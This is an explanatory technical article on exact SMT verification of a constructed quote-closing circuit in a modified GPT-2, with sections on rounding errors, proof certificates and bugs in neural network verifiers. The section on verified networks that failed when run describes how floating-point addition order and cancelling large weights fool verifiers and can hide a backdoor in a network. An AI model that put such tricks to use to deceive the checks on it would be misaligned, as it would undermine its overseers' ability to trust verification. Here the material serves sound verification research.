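At GPT-2 scale, Somani used a stricter method. He froze every weight except the program heads' value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, which he calls readouts. He also recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every frozen parameter so that others can confirm none of them changed.

To see why this prevents a new bypass, suppose someone deletes the program heads after training by setting c(i) to zero at every position:

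1. The components before the program heads use only frozen weights, so their outputs are the same as before training.
2. The deleted heads contribute zero, whatever values W_V and W_O have.
3. The later components therefore read the same vectors as before training and process them with frozen weights.

If several layers have program heads, the same argument applies to each layer in turn. Without its program heads, the model gives exactly the same output after training as before on every possible input, not just the 1,280 prompts. Training therefore cannot have created a bypass that produces the behaviour without these heads, because such a bypass would change that output.

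Freezing makes a bypass impossible, whereas the healing objectives only penalized it. This holds only if every trained weight loses its effect when the program heads are deleted. In GPT-2, each attention layer adds a constant vector shared by all its heads. Training that vector would invalidate the argument, because it would stay in the residual stream after the program heads are deleted.

The same argument shows that training the readouts leaves existing bypasses intact. Training cannot change the model's margin for the correct quote when the program heads are deleted, so if the model answered correctly without them before training, it still does afterward. Somani found that the model closed 1,256 of the 1,280 quotes correctly without the circuit's two original heads. If the programs replaced exactly those two heads, the altered model must give the same 1,256 correct answers when the programs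 are deleted.

Training can also create new routes through the program heads. A head may write a signal that a later frozen component amplifies. Such a route is not a bypass, because deleting the head removes it, but it is a reason to extract the circuit again after training.

### Folding a prompt into numbers

The new circuit has three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → head 7.11 → logits.

MLP 0 is the MLP block in the first layer, and 7.11 is head 11 in layer 7, counting from zero. The verifier evaluates this circuit separately for each prompt, in exact fractions. Somani calls this folding, and it works as follows:

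1. The program determines the attention weights.
2. The verifier calculates the weighted sums that enter the LeakyReLU units in MLP 0. The sign of each sum determines its case. If a sum is exactly zero, both cases give zero.
3. Everything that remains is linear, so the verifier multiplies it out to get one fraction for each candidate's logit.
4. For the robustness claim, the verifier adds an unknown disturbance η to the final residual, which turns the logits into linear functions of η.

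An MLP block in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 units, so an unknown input could produce up to 2³⁰⁷² combinations of cases. For a fixed prompt and position, only one combination is possible.

**Example – two folded prompts**

Each vector is a single number, and the program selects only the opening quote. The opening quote's embedding e is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. MLP 0 has one unit, which computes h = 2e + 1/2 and multiplies h by 1/10 if it is negative. The head multiplies the result by 1/5 to give the final residual r. The logits are r + η for the double quote and −(r + η) for the single quote.

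| Opening quote | h | After LeakyReLU | r | logit(double) − logit(single) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double | 5/2 | 5/2 | 1/2 | 1 + 2η |
| single | −3/2 | −3/20 | −3/100 | −3/50 + 2η |

With η = 0, the difference is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote, so both decisions are correct. If η is between −1/100 and 1/100, the difference for the single quote is at most −1/25, so that decision remains correct.

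To test whether an edge is necessary, the verifier folds each prompt again with that edge deleted. Without the edge from the embedding to MLP 0, h is 1/2 for both prompts, and the circuit always chooses the double quote.

### The result on 1,280 prompts

Somani reports the following results for the three-edge circuit:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence to the reference program | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
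| Invariance to irrelevant changes | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each edge |
| Robustness at ε = 0.01 | Holds on all 1,280 prompts, with a smallest radius of 0.01515 |

The full check took 66.61 seconds. The verifier's one-time calculations took about 16 seconds, and folding the prompts took about 51 seconds, or 0.04 seconds per prompt.

Because this radius is exact, the robustness claim would be false at ε = 0.02.

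#### What 640 witnesses mean

The number 640 follows almost entirely from the circuit's shape and the choice of prompts, so it is a weaker result than it seems. Half of the 1,280 prompts need a double quote and half need a single one. The three edges form a single chain, so deleting any of them leaves no path from the embedding to the logits. If the program's attention weights always have the same total, the damaged circuit gives the same scores for every prompt and always chooses the same quote, which is correct for 640 prompts and wrong for the other 640.

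Any correct circuit of this shape would therefore have 640 witnesses per edge on a balanced domain. The count confirms that the circuit has no second path, which the list of edges already shows. In a circuit with several parallel paths, the counts could differ between edges and would be more informative.

The other results also overlap. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant changes, equivalence implies invariance. With only two candidate tokens, the robustness radius is the margin divided by the same constant for every prompt. So the 1,280 margins and the circuit's shape are enough to derive all four results.

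#### How little the circuit has to compute

In this circuit, MLP 0 reads only the embedding, which depends on one token and its position. If the program selects only the opening quote, the logits depend on that token and its position, not on the rest of the prompt.

The 1,280 prompts may therefore involve far fewer different calculations. The program also does the harder part of the task, finding the opening quote among the other tokens, so the learned part only has to tell whether that quote is single or double.

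This structure could also make it possible to extend the proof with little extra work. If someone proved that the program selects only the opening quote in every prompt in a larger set, the existing results would cover the prompts whose opening quote and position match a verified case. Somani does not claim this, and his results apply only to the listed prompts.

### What is left for the solver

After folding, the first three claims contain no variables. For the single quote in the example, the equivalence query is:

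```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(assert (<= (/ 3 50) 0))   ; claim, negated
(check-sat)
```

The solver only has to check that 3/50 is greater than zero, and it returns unsat. A few lines of Python with exact fractions could do the same. The robustness query contains the unknown η, but the radius formula gives the answer without a search. Somani reports that these final comparisons took no measurable solver time and says the construction reduced verification to exact arithmetic without search.

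The proof is still valid. It shows that a researcher can build a circuit of this width that needs no search, but it does not show that SMT solvers can search GPT-2-scale circuits.

The proof now depends on the code that does the folding. To test that code, Somani also encoded eight prompts in the older way, with a variable for every intermediate value and all the LeakyReLU cases left for the solver. The two methods agreed on all eight. The test would probably have revealed a systematic mistake, but it covered only 0.6% of the domain and might have missed an error that affects rare cases, such as a sum that is exactly zero.

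If the disturbance entered earlier, at the embedding, some of the 3,072 units might switch between their two cases, and the solver would have to search through the possible combinations. The query would still be in linear real arithmetic, because the program head's attention weights depend on the tokens and not on the disturbed vectors. A sparsemax head would introduce products of unknowns.

### What is proved, measured and not claimed

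| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Proved | The isolated three-edge circuit satisfies the four claims on the 1,280 listed prompts, in exact arithmetic |
| Proved | Training the readouts created no route around the program heads |
| Measured | Removing normalization raised the model's loss by 0.0087 |
| Measured | The model had a backup route for closing quotes before the programs were installed |
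| Not claimed | The circuit is correct on other prompts or on texts of any length |
| Not claimed | The correct quote scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary |
| Not claimed | The circuit is the smallest possible, or the only route to the behaviour |
| Not claimed | The unmodified model works this way |

Somani records a counterexample that a solver found outside the limited domain of prompts, so the claim would be false if extended to every possible input.

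He also has no held-out prompts for the rebuilt circuit, because he used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, train the readouts, extract the circuit and verify it. The readouts of one GPT-2 head contain 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, so a perfect score on the training prompts alone would not be surprising. The proof is valid for those prompts however the weights were found, but the score doesn't estimate how often the circuit would fail on new ones. The earlier versions of the circuit were tested on new prompts, but they used learned attention, so their scores don't apply to the rebuilt one.

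### The objection that this is a different model

This proof arguably doesn't show how GPT-2 closes quotes. Somani's starting model already differed from GPT-2 in its attention, activation function and normalization. That model's original heads found the opening quote with learned queries and keys, and the proof doesn't cover that mechanism.

MLP 0 stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained enough information to separate the two types of quote before the programs were installed. This is weak evidence of a quote-detecting mechanism, because a trained readout with this many weights could probably separate a few quote tokens using almost any vectors that differ between them.

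Somani does not dispute that the object is different. He calls it a "constructed and calibrated artifact" and says that, at scale, "we must build the object we can verify". He first looked for an exact sparse circuit in the existing model but gave up after three rounds of tests.

His reply is convincing if the aim is to build a system with a guaranteed component. Engineers often restrict a design so that they can check it, and someone who plans to use the altered model needs a proof about that model. His reply does not satisfy a reader who wants an explanation of the original model.

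Even for the altered model, the proof covers only the circuit in isolation. In the running model, all the other components also add to the final residual. Their contributions are probably far larger than the disturbances that the robustness result allows, since entries of the full model's final residual typically vary by about 0.303, roughly twenty times the smallest radius. Running the full altered model on all 1,280 prompts would show whether it makes the same decisions.

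The method has also produced a small circuit at this scale for only one of the two tasks. For behaviours spread across many heads, such as bracket type in this model, Somani suggests more training to move the behaviour into a program. This would take the method even further from explaining what the model originally learned.

He also suggests trying the method on ordinary softmax models, because the proof does not encode the parts of the model outside the circuit. The three-edge circuit contains no sparsemax head, so the proof did not require replacing softmax with sparsemax. A proof for an ordinary model would still need a way to handle GELU in MLP 0 and the final normalization, and he has not yet tested the idea.

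### Approximate programs and sparse weights

Other researchers have replaced far more heads with programs by accepting an approximate match. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded the attention weights of every head in four language models on simple children's stories. They gave a summary of each head's strongest weights to another language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention from the text. That model could revise each function once, using examples of the function's best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, for about $150.

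Hayes and colleagues score a program by comparing its predicted attention weights with the head's real ones. They add up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of positions, then divide by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first, the score is 0.7/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 54%. A program can therefore choose the most important position and still get a modest score.

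For each head, Hayes and colleagues then chose the best program from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The main text gives an average score of 69% for GPT-2, but an appendix gives 61%. The programs only approximate the heads, and they were tested on held-out text without any proofs about them.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. The baseline for comparison is deleting the same heads, which was worse in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected. On question-answering tasks, GPT-2 performed about equally well with either method until roughly half its heads were affected.

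Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the earliest replacements contribute little to the output. A program can therefore match a head's attention closely without having an important effect on the output, just as Somani's retrained model could behave correctly while bypassing its programs. To show that a program matters, a researcher has to test the model with the program deleted as well as with it installed.

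Gao and colleagues keep learned attention and make the weights sparse instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. At the same loss, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models. Their quote circuit has the same layout as Somani's, but its attention head learned the rule for finding the quote during training, so the circuit is better evidence of what a transformer can learn by itself.

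Gao and colleagues' evidence for the circuit comes from ablation, not proof. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and found that the circuit still performed the task. Deleting the circuit from the full model severely harmed performance. They say that replacing values with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that stronger tests are necessary. They also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

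To connect sparse circuits with ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps that translate each model's internal vectors into the other's. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and applying the translated change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to produce a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable function, unlike those in the ordinary models tested.

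Sparse weights could also reduce the problem of multiplying variables together. In Gao and colleagues' quote circuit, the head multiplies one query entry by one key entry, whereas a GPT-2 head adds up 64 such products. The query at the last position is also constant, so the attention scores are linear in the keys even if the rest of the text is unknown. The circuit still multiplies attention weights by values and still uses softmax and GELU. In the May version of his preprint, Somani proposed training with enforced sparsity to make circuits smaller before verification. Combining such training with sparsemax and LeakyReLU might give a solver a circuit whose attention the model learned.

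## From exact arithmetic to the running network

The solver uses exact fractions, whereas PyTorch usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds the result of each operation. Somani states that his proofs apply to the exported circuit in exact arithmetic and don't establish bit-for-bit agreement with every piece of hardware.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Unlike in exact arithmetic, the order in which we add floating-point numbers can change the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 has no effect and the result is 0. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 2020.

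**Example – a decision that depends on the order**

A circuit uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic to choose between a double quote and a single quote. The logit for the double quote is the sum of 8, 2⁻²² and −8, and the logit for the single quote is 2⁻²³. Just above 8, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart, so 8 + 2⁻²² rounds to 8.

| Calculation | logit(double) | logit(single) | Decision |
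|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | 2⁻²² | 2⁻²³ | double |
| (8 + 2⁻²²) − 8, rounded | 0 | 2⁻²³ | single |
| (8 − 8) + 2⁻²², rounded | 2⁻²² | 2⁻²³ | double |

The exact margin is 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012, and the rounding error in the second row is twice that. A solver would correctly prove that the circuit chooses the double quote, but a computer that adds the numbers in the second row's order would choose the single quote.

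A saved model usually doesn't specify this order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, does not fully specify how software will do the calculation. For instance, fast convolution algorithms give slightly different outputs from direct ones. *TAO* (2025) notes that results can also vary when software merges several operations into one or schedules them differently.

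### Verified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such differences can invalidate a verifier's result. They trained small image classifiers and used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust, then searched for a permitted change to the image that made the running code classify it differently. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases.

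| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster but rounds less accurately, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 contradictions. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, because the search targeted images at the edge of robustness. MIPVerify's solver also calculates in floating point, so some of the error may come from the verifier.

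Zombori and colleagues exploited an error of that second kind. They built a network in which one unit computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier's solver can add in a different order, get 0, and so miss any behaviour that depends on this unit. All three solvers they tried made this mistake on every version of the simple network. Zombori and colleagues also used the trick to hide a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the image.

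An exact solver would get 1 and find the hidden behaviour. But exact arithmetic fails in the opposite case, where large numbers cancel on paper but leave rounding errors in the running network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrated this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses only exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The certifier computes a bound on how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and accepts an input if no permitted change could reduce the margin to zero.

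On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for image changes of size 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. At the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search around the accepted test images found none. Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the MNIST model's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, these two edits almost entirely cancel. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a permitted image change that altered the running network's answer. Similar edits to the other two models produced 204 and 370 false guarantees.

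Rounding therefore seems a small risk for a normally trained network with comfortable margins. The risk is much greater if whoever supplies the weights wants to deceive the verifier. Murray also cites research on backdoors that appear only under a particular order of addition or numerical precision, so a test on a different machine could miss them.

### How closely the encoded circuits match PyTorch

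For the quote circuit at GPT-2 scale, Somani's exact encoder and PyTorch gave candidate logits that differed by at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. If both logits are off by this much in opposite directions, the margin changes by 2.22 × 10⁻⁸.

The circuit's margins are almost certainly far larger than 2.22 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest margin equals the smallest robustness radius, 0.01515, times the L1 norm of the difference between the two quotes' output vectors. For this margin to be as small as 2.22 × 10⁻⁸, the norm would have to be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, an average difference of two billionths in each of the vectors' 768 entries. Such a small difference is implausible in a trained model that distinguishes the two quotes.

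The second check is that the folded and full encodings agree on eight prompts. Building the full encoding takes about 494 seconds per prompt, so testing all 1,280 would take about a week. This comparison checks the folding code, but the two encodings could agree and still share a mistake in the exported weights. The comparison with PyTorch is more likely to reveal such a mistake.

For a third check, Somani removed LayerNorm from the full model, merged what remained into the next layers, and compared the logits before and after merging. They initially differed widely, but he had run the comparison in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. When he merged the layers in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the models in 32-bit, the largest difference was 6.58 × 10⁻⁵, and the models agreed on the highest-scoring token. An algebraic mistake would not have disappeared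 at higher precision, so rounding probably caused the original discrepancy. A verified circuit meant to run in BF16 would still need the comparison repeated in that format.

#### Why a measured error is not a proof

For a single prompt, the exact encoder gives the true value, so the difference from PyTorch's value is the actual error in that run. If a researcher runs every prompt in the domain and the decisions match, the runs establish how that software and hardware behaved on those prompts.

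A different graphics card or version of PyTorch may add numbers in a different order and produce a larger error. The robustness claim also covers infinitely many disturbances, and tests in PyTorch can cover only a sample of them. The small measured error makes a mismatch unlikely in both cases, but doesn't rule it out.

### Using a margin to absorb rounding errors

Closing this gap requires proving a bound E on the error in each logit, for every input and every order of addition the claim is meant to cover. The running circuit then makes the same decision as the exact one whenever the exact margin is greater than 2E.

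For a sum of n products w(i) · r(i), standard error analysis gives the bound

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ |w(i)| · |r(i)|,

where u is the largest relative error of one rounded operation, or 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. It holds for any order of addition, provided no number becomes too large for the format. A complete bound adds a tiny term for results very close to zero.

**Example – the last multiplication in a circuit of width 768**

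With n = 768 and 32-bit numbers, the first factor is about 0.000046. Suppose the absolute values of the products add up to 10 for each of two logits. Each logit then has an error of at most 0.00046, so rounding at this step can't change which logit is larger if the margin between them is above 0.00092.

If the computer rounded every result to BF16, u would be 2⁻⁸ and the first factor would be about 19. The bound would then allow an error as large as 190, which makes it useless. Accelerators often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which is far more accurate. A useful proof for such hardware has to model both precisions.

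Errors from earlier layers also matter. If D(k) is a limit on the error after layer k, Murray calculates

D(k) = α(k) · D(k − 1) + β(k),

where α(k) is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and β(k) limits the new rounding error. To cover a whole region of inputs, Murray's certifier requires

running margin − L · ε − E(centre) − E(region) > 0.

Here ε is the size of the permitted change and L · ε is the most the exact margin can fall. The certifier subtracts two error limits, one for going from the running network to exact arithmetic at the original input and one for going back at the changed input.

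This certifier rejected every false guarantee that Murray had found. Accounting for rounding in the network slightly reduced the share of test images it accepted on MNIST, from 95.74% to 95.50%, but the drop was much larger on CIFAR-10, from 46.12% to 18.90%.

Murray recovered part of this loss by also running the network on each input in 64-bit arithmetic. The measured difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit runs, plus a proven bound on the 64-bit error, gives a valid bound on the 32-bit error for that input. The 64-bit run also gives tighter bounds on the size of the numbers inside the network. Together, these two improvements raised the acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 to 32.95%.

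The theory applies to ordinary feedforward networks whose activation functions don't round, such as ReLU. LeakyReLU usually does round, because it multiplies negative inputs by a slope. Murray expects this rounding and the additions in residual connections to each add one term to the bound. For a transformer circuit, the bound would also have to account for the sums inside attention.

If someone proved that rounding never changes an entry of the final residual by more than 0.01, Somani's robustness proof would already cover those errors. Only the last matrix multiplication would need a separate limit on its rounding error, and the smallest robustness radius, 0.01515, leaves some room for it.

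#### Changing the network or checking the software

Jia and Rinard warn against using an arbitrary safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Without a proven limit on the computer's error, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough. They suggest instead restricting every activation to a multiple of s and every weight to a multiple of t, so that every exact sum of products is a multiple of s · t. As long as the computer's error is less than half of s · t, rounding to the nearest multiple of s · t recovers the exact result on any machine.

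Others translate the network into a C program, which specifies the order of operations, and verify the program. According to Murray, the networks in one benchmark for this approach have up to 170,000 parameters, and current program verifiers solve few of the benchmark's cases. Somani's model has about 8,000 parameters, but its use of attention could make it difficult to verify.

*TAO* instead checks whether someone else ran the stated network correctly. It accepts small differences in each operation, and if two parties disagree, it traces the dispute to a single operation. This could help people who use a model over the internet and can't see its weights. But it sets the limits on these differences partly from measured errors, so an accepted result still might not match the decision exact arithmetic would give.

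### What else has to be correct

Besides rounding, errors can come from the solver, the encoding, the stated property or the code that exports the weights.

| Part | Example of a mistake | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Export code | It exports an older copy of the weights | Compare file hashes and logits with the running model |
| Encoding | It omits a constant vector | Compare it with a separately written encoding |
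| Stated property | It uses a quote token that includes a leading space instead of the plain one | Inspect the tokens and test known right and wrong answers |
| Solver | It returns unsat although a solution exists | Check a proof certificate |

Somani's records identify the candidate tokens and include hashes of the prompts and the tokenizer's vocabulary. But matching hashes don't show that the files contain the right prompts or that the property expresses what the researcher meant.

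A verified theory can still depend on unverified code, as in Murray's certifier. Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python with no such proof.

### Certificates for an unsat answer

Unlike a sat answer, an unsat answer comes with no assignment to test, so it needs a proof certificate as evidence. For linear inequalities, the certificate is a Farkas combination, a list of non-negative multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious contradiction.

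**Example – two contradictory inequalities**

x + 2y ≤ 3

−2x − 4y ≤ −8

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so no values of x and y satisfy both. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (2, 1), and checking it takes only a few multiplications and additions. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory list of inequalities of this form.

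A proof about a network with ReLUs needs one Farkas combination for each case the solver examined. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) stores these cases in a proof tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branch point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf holds the combination for its case.

The earlier one-unit query was whether the output y can exceed 22. In the active case, y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. Adding twice x₁ ≤ 1 to three times x₂ ≤ 7 gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 23, so y ≤ 22. In the inactive case, y = 0. These are the only two cases, and both contradict y > 22, so y cannot exceed 22.

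A separate program, the checker, can confirm the tree without repeating the search:

1. It compares the query at the root with the original query.
2. It checks that each branch point covers all cases.
3. It checks any bounds that the verifier derived along the way. For example, a ReLU whose input is never positive has an output of at most zero.
4. It checks the contradiction at each end.

If one of the contradictions fails because of a numerical error in the verifier, another proof-producing solver can try to prove that part.

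The tree can be very large because a difficult search may go through exponentially many cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore looks for ways to make these proofs smaller.

A checker is simpler than a verifier, but it can also contain mistakes. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) aim to prove that the checker is correct. The later paper uses Imandra, a theorem prover, to prove a version of the Farkas lemma for unsat answers, and converts existing certificates into the form this version requires.

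Even a checker that has been proved correct confirms only that the formula has no solution, not that it describes the right circuit. The final comparisons in Somani's folded circuit are so simple that a certificate would add little. A separate program that recalculates the fractions from the exported weights would be a more useful check, and his published records for each prompt would make the results easier to compare.

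### Errors found in verifiers

Competitions have usually tested verifiers by comparing their answers. This method fails when one verifier reports a proof and no other program finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported verifying every case in a benchmark of vision transformers. Its results later turned out unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on cases with known answers. It uses 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 planted inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The tests revealed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

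The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every case in it has a counterexample, so an unsat answer probably indicates a bug. The benchmark can reveal bugs but can't prove a verifier correct, because a verifier may handle all the planted cases correctly and fail on others.

These findings matter for circuits because Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify that their circuits match the full models. Murray also lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. The guarantee for a certified circuit depends on the verifier having made no mistake on the queries involved, though none of this shows that a particular circuit is wrong. Checkable certificates would reduce this dependence, but Zhou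 and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier, so they can't check the answers of most others.
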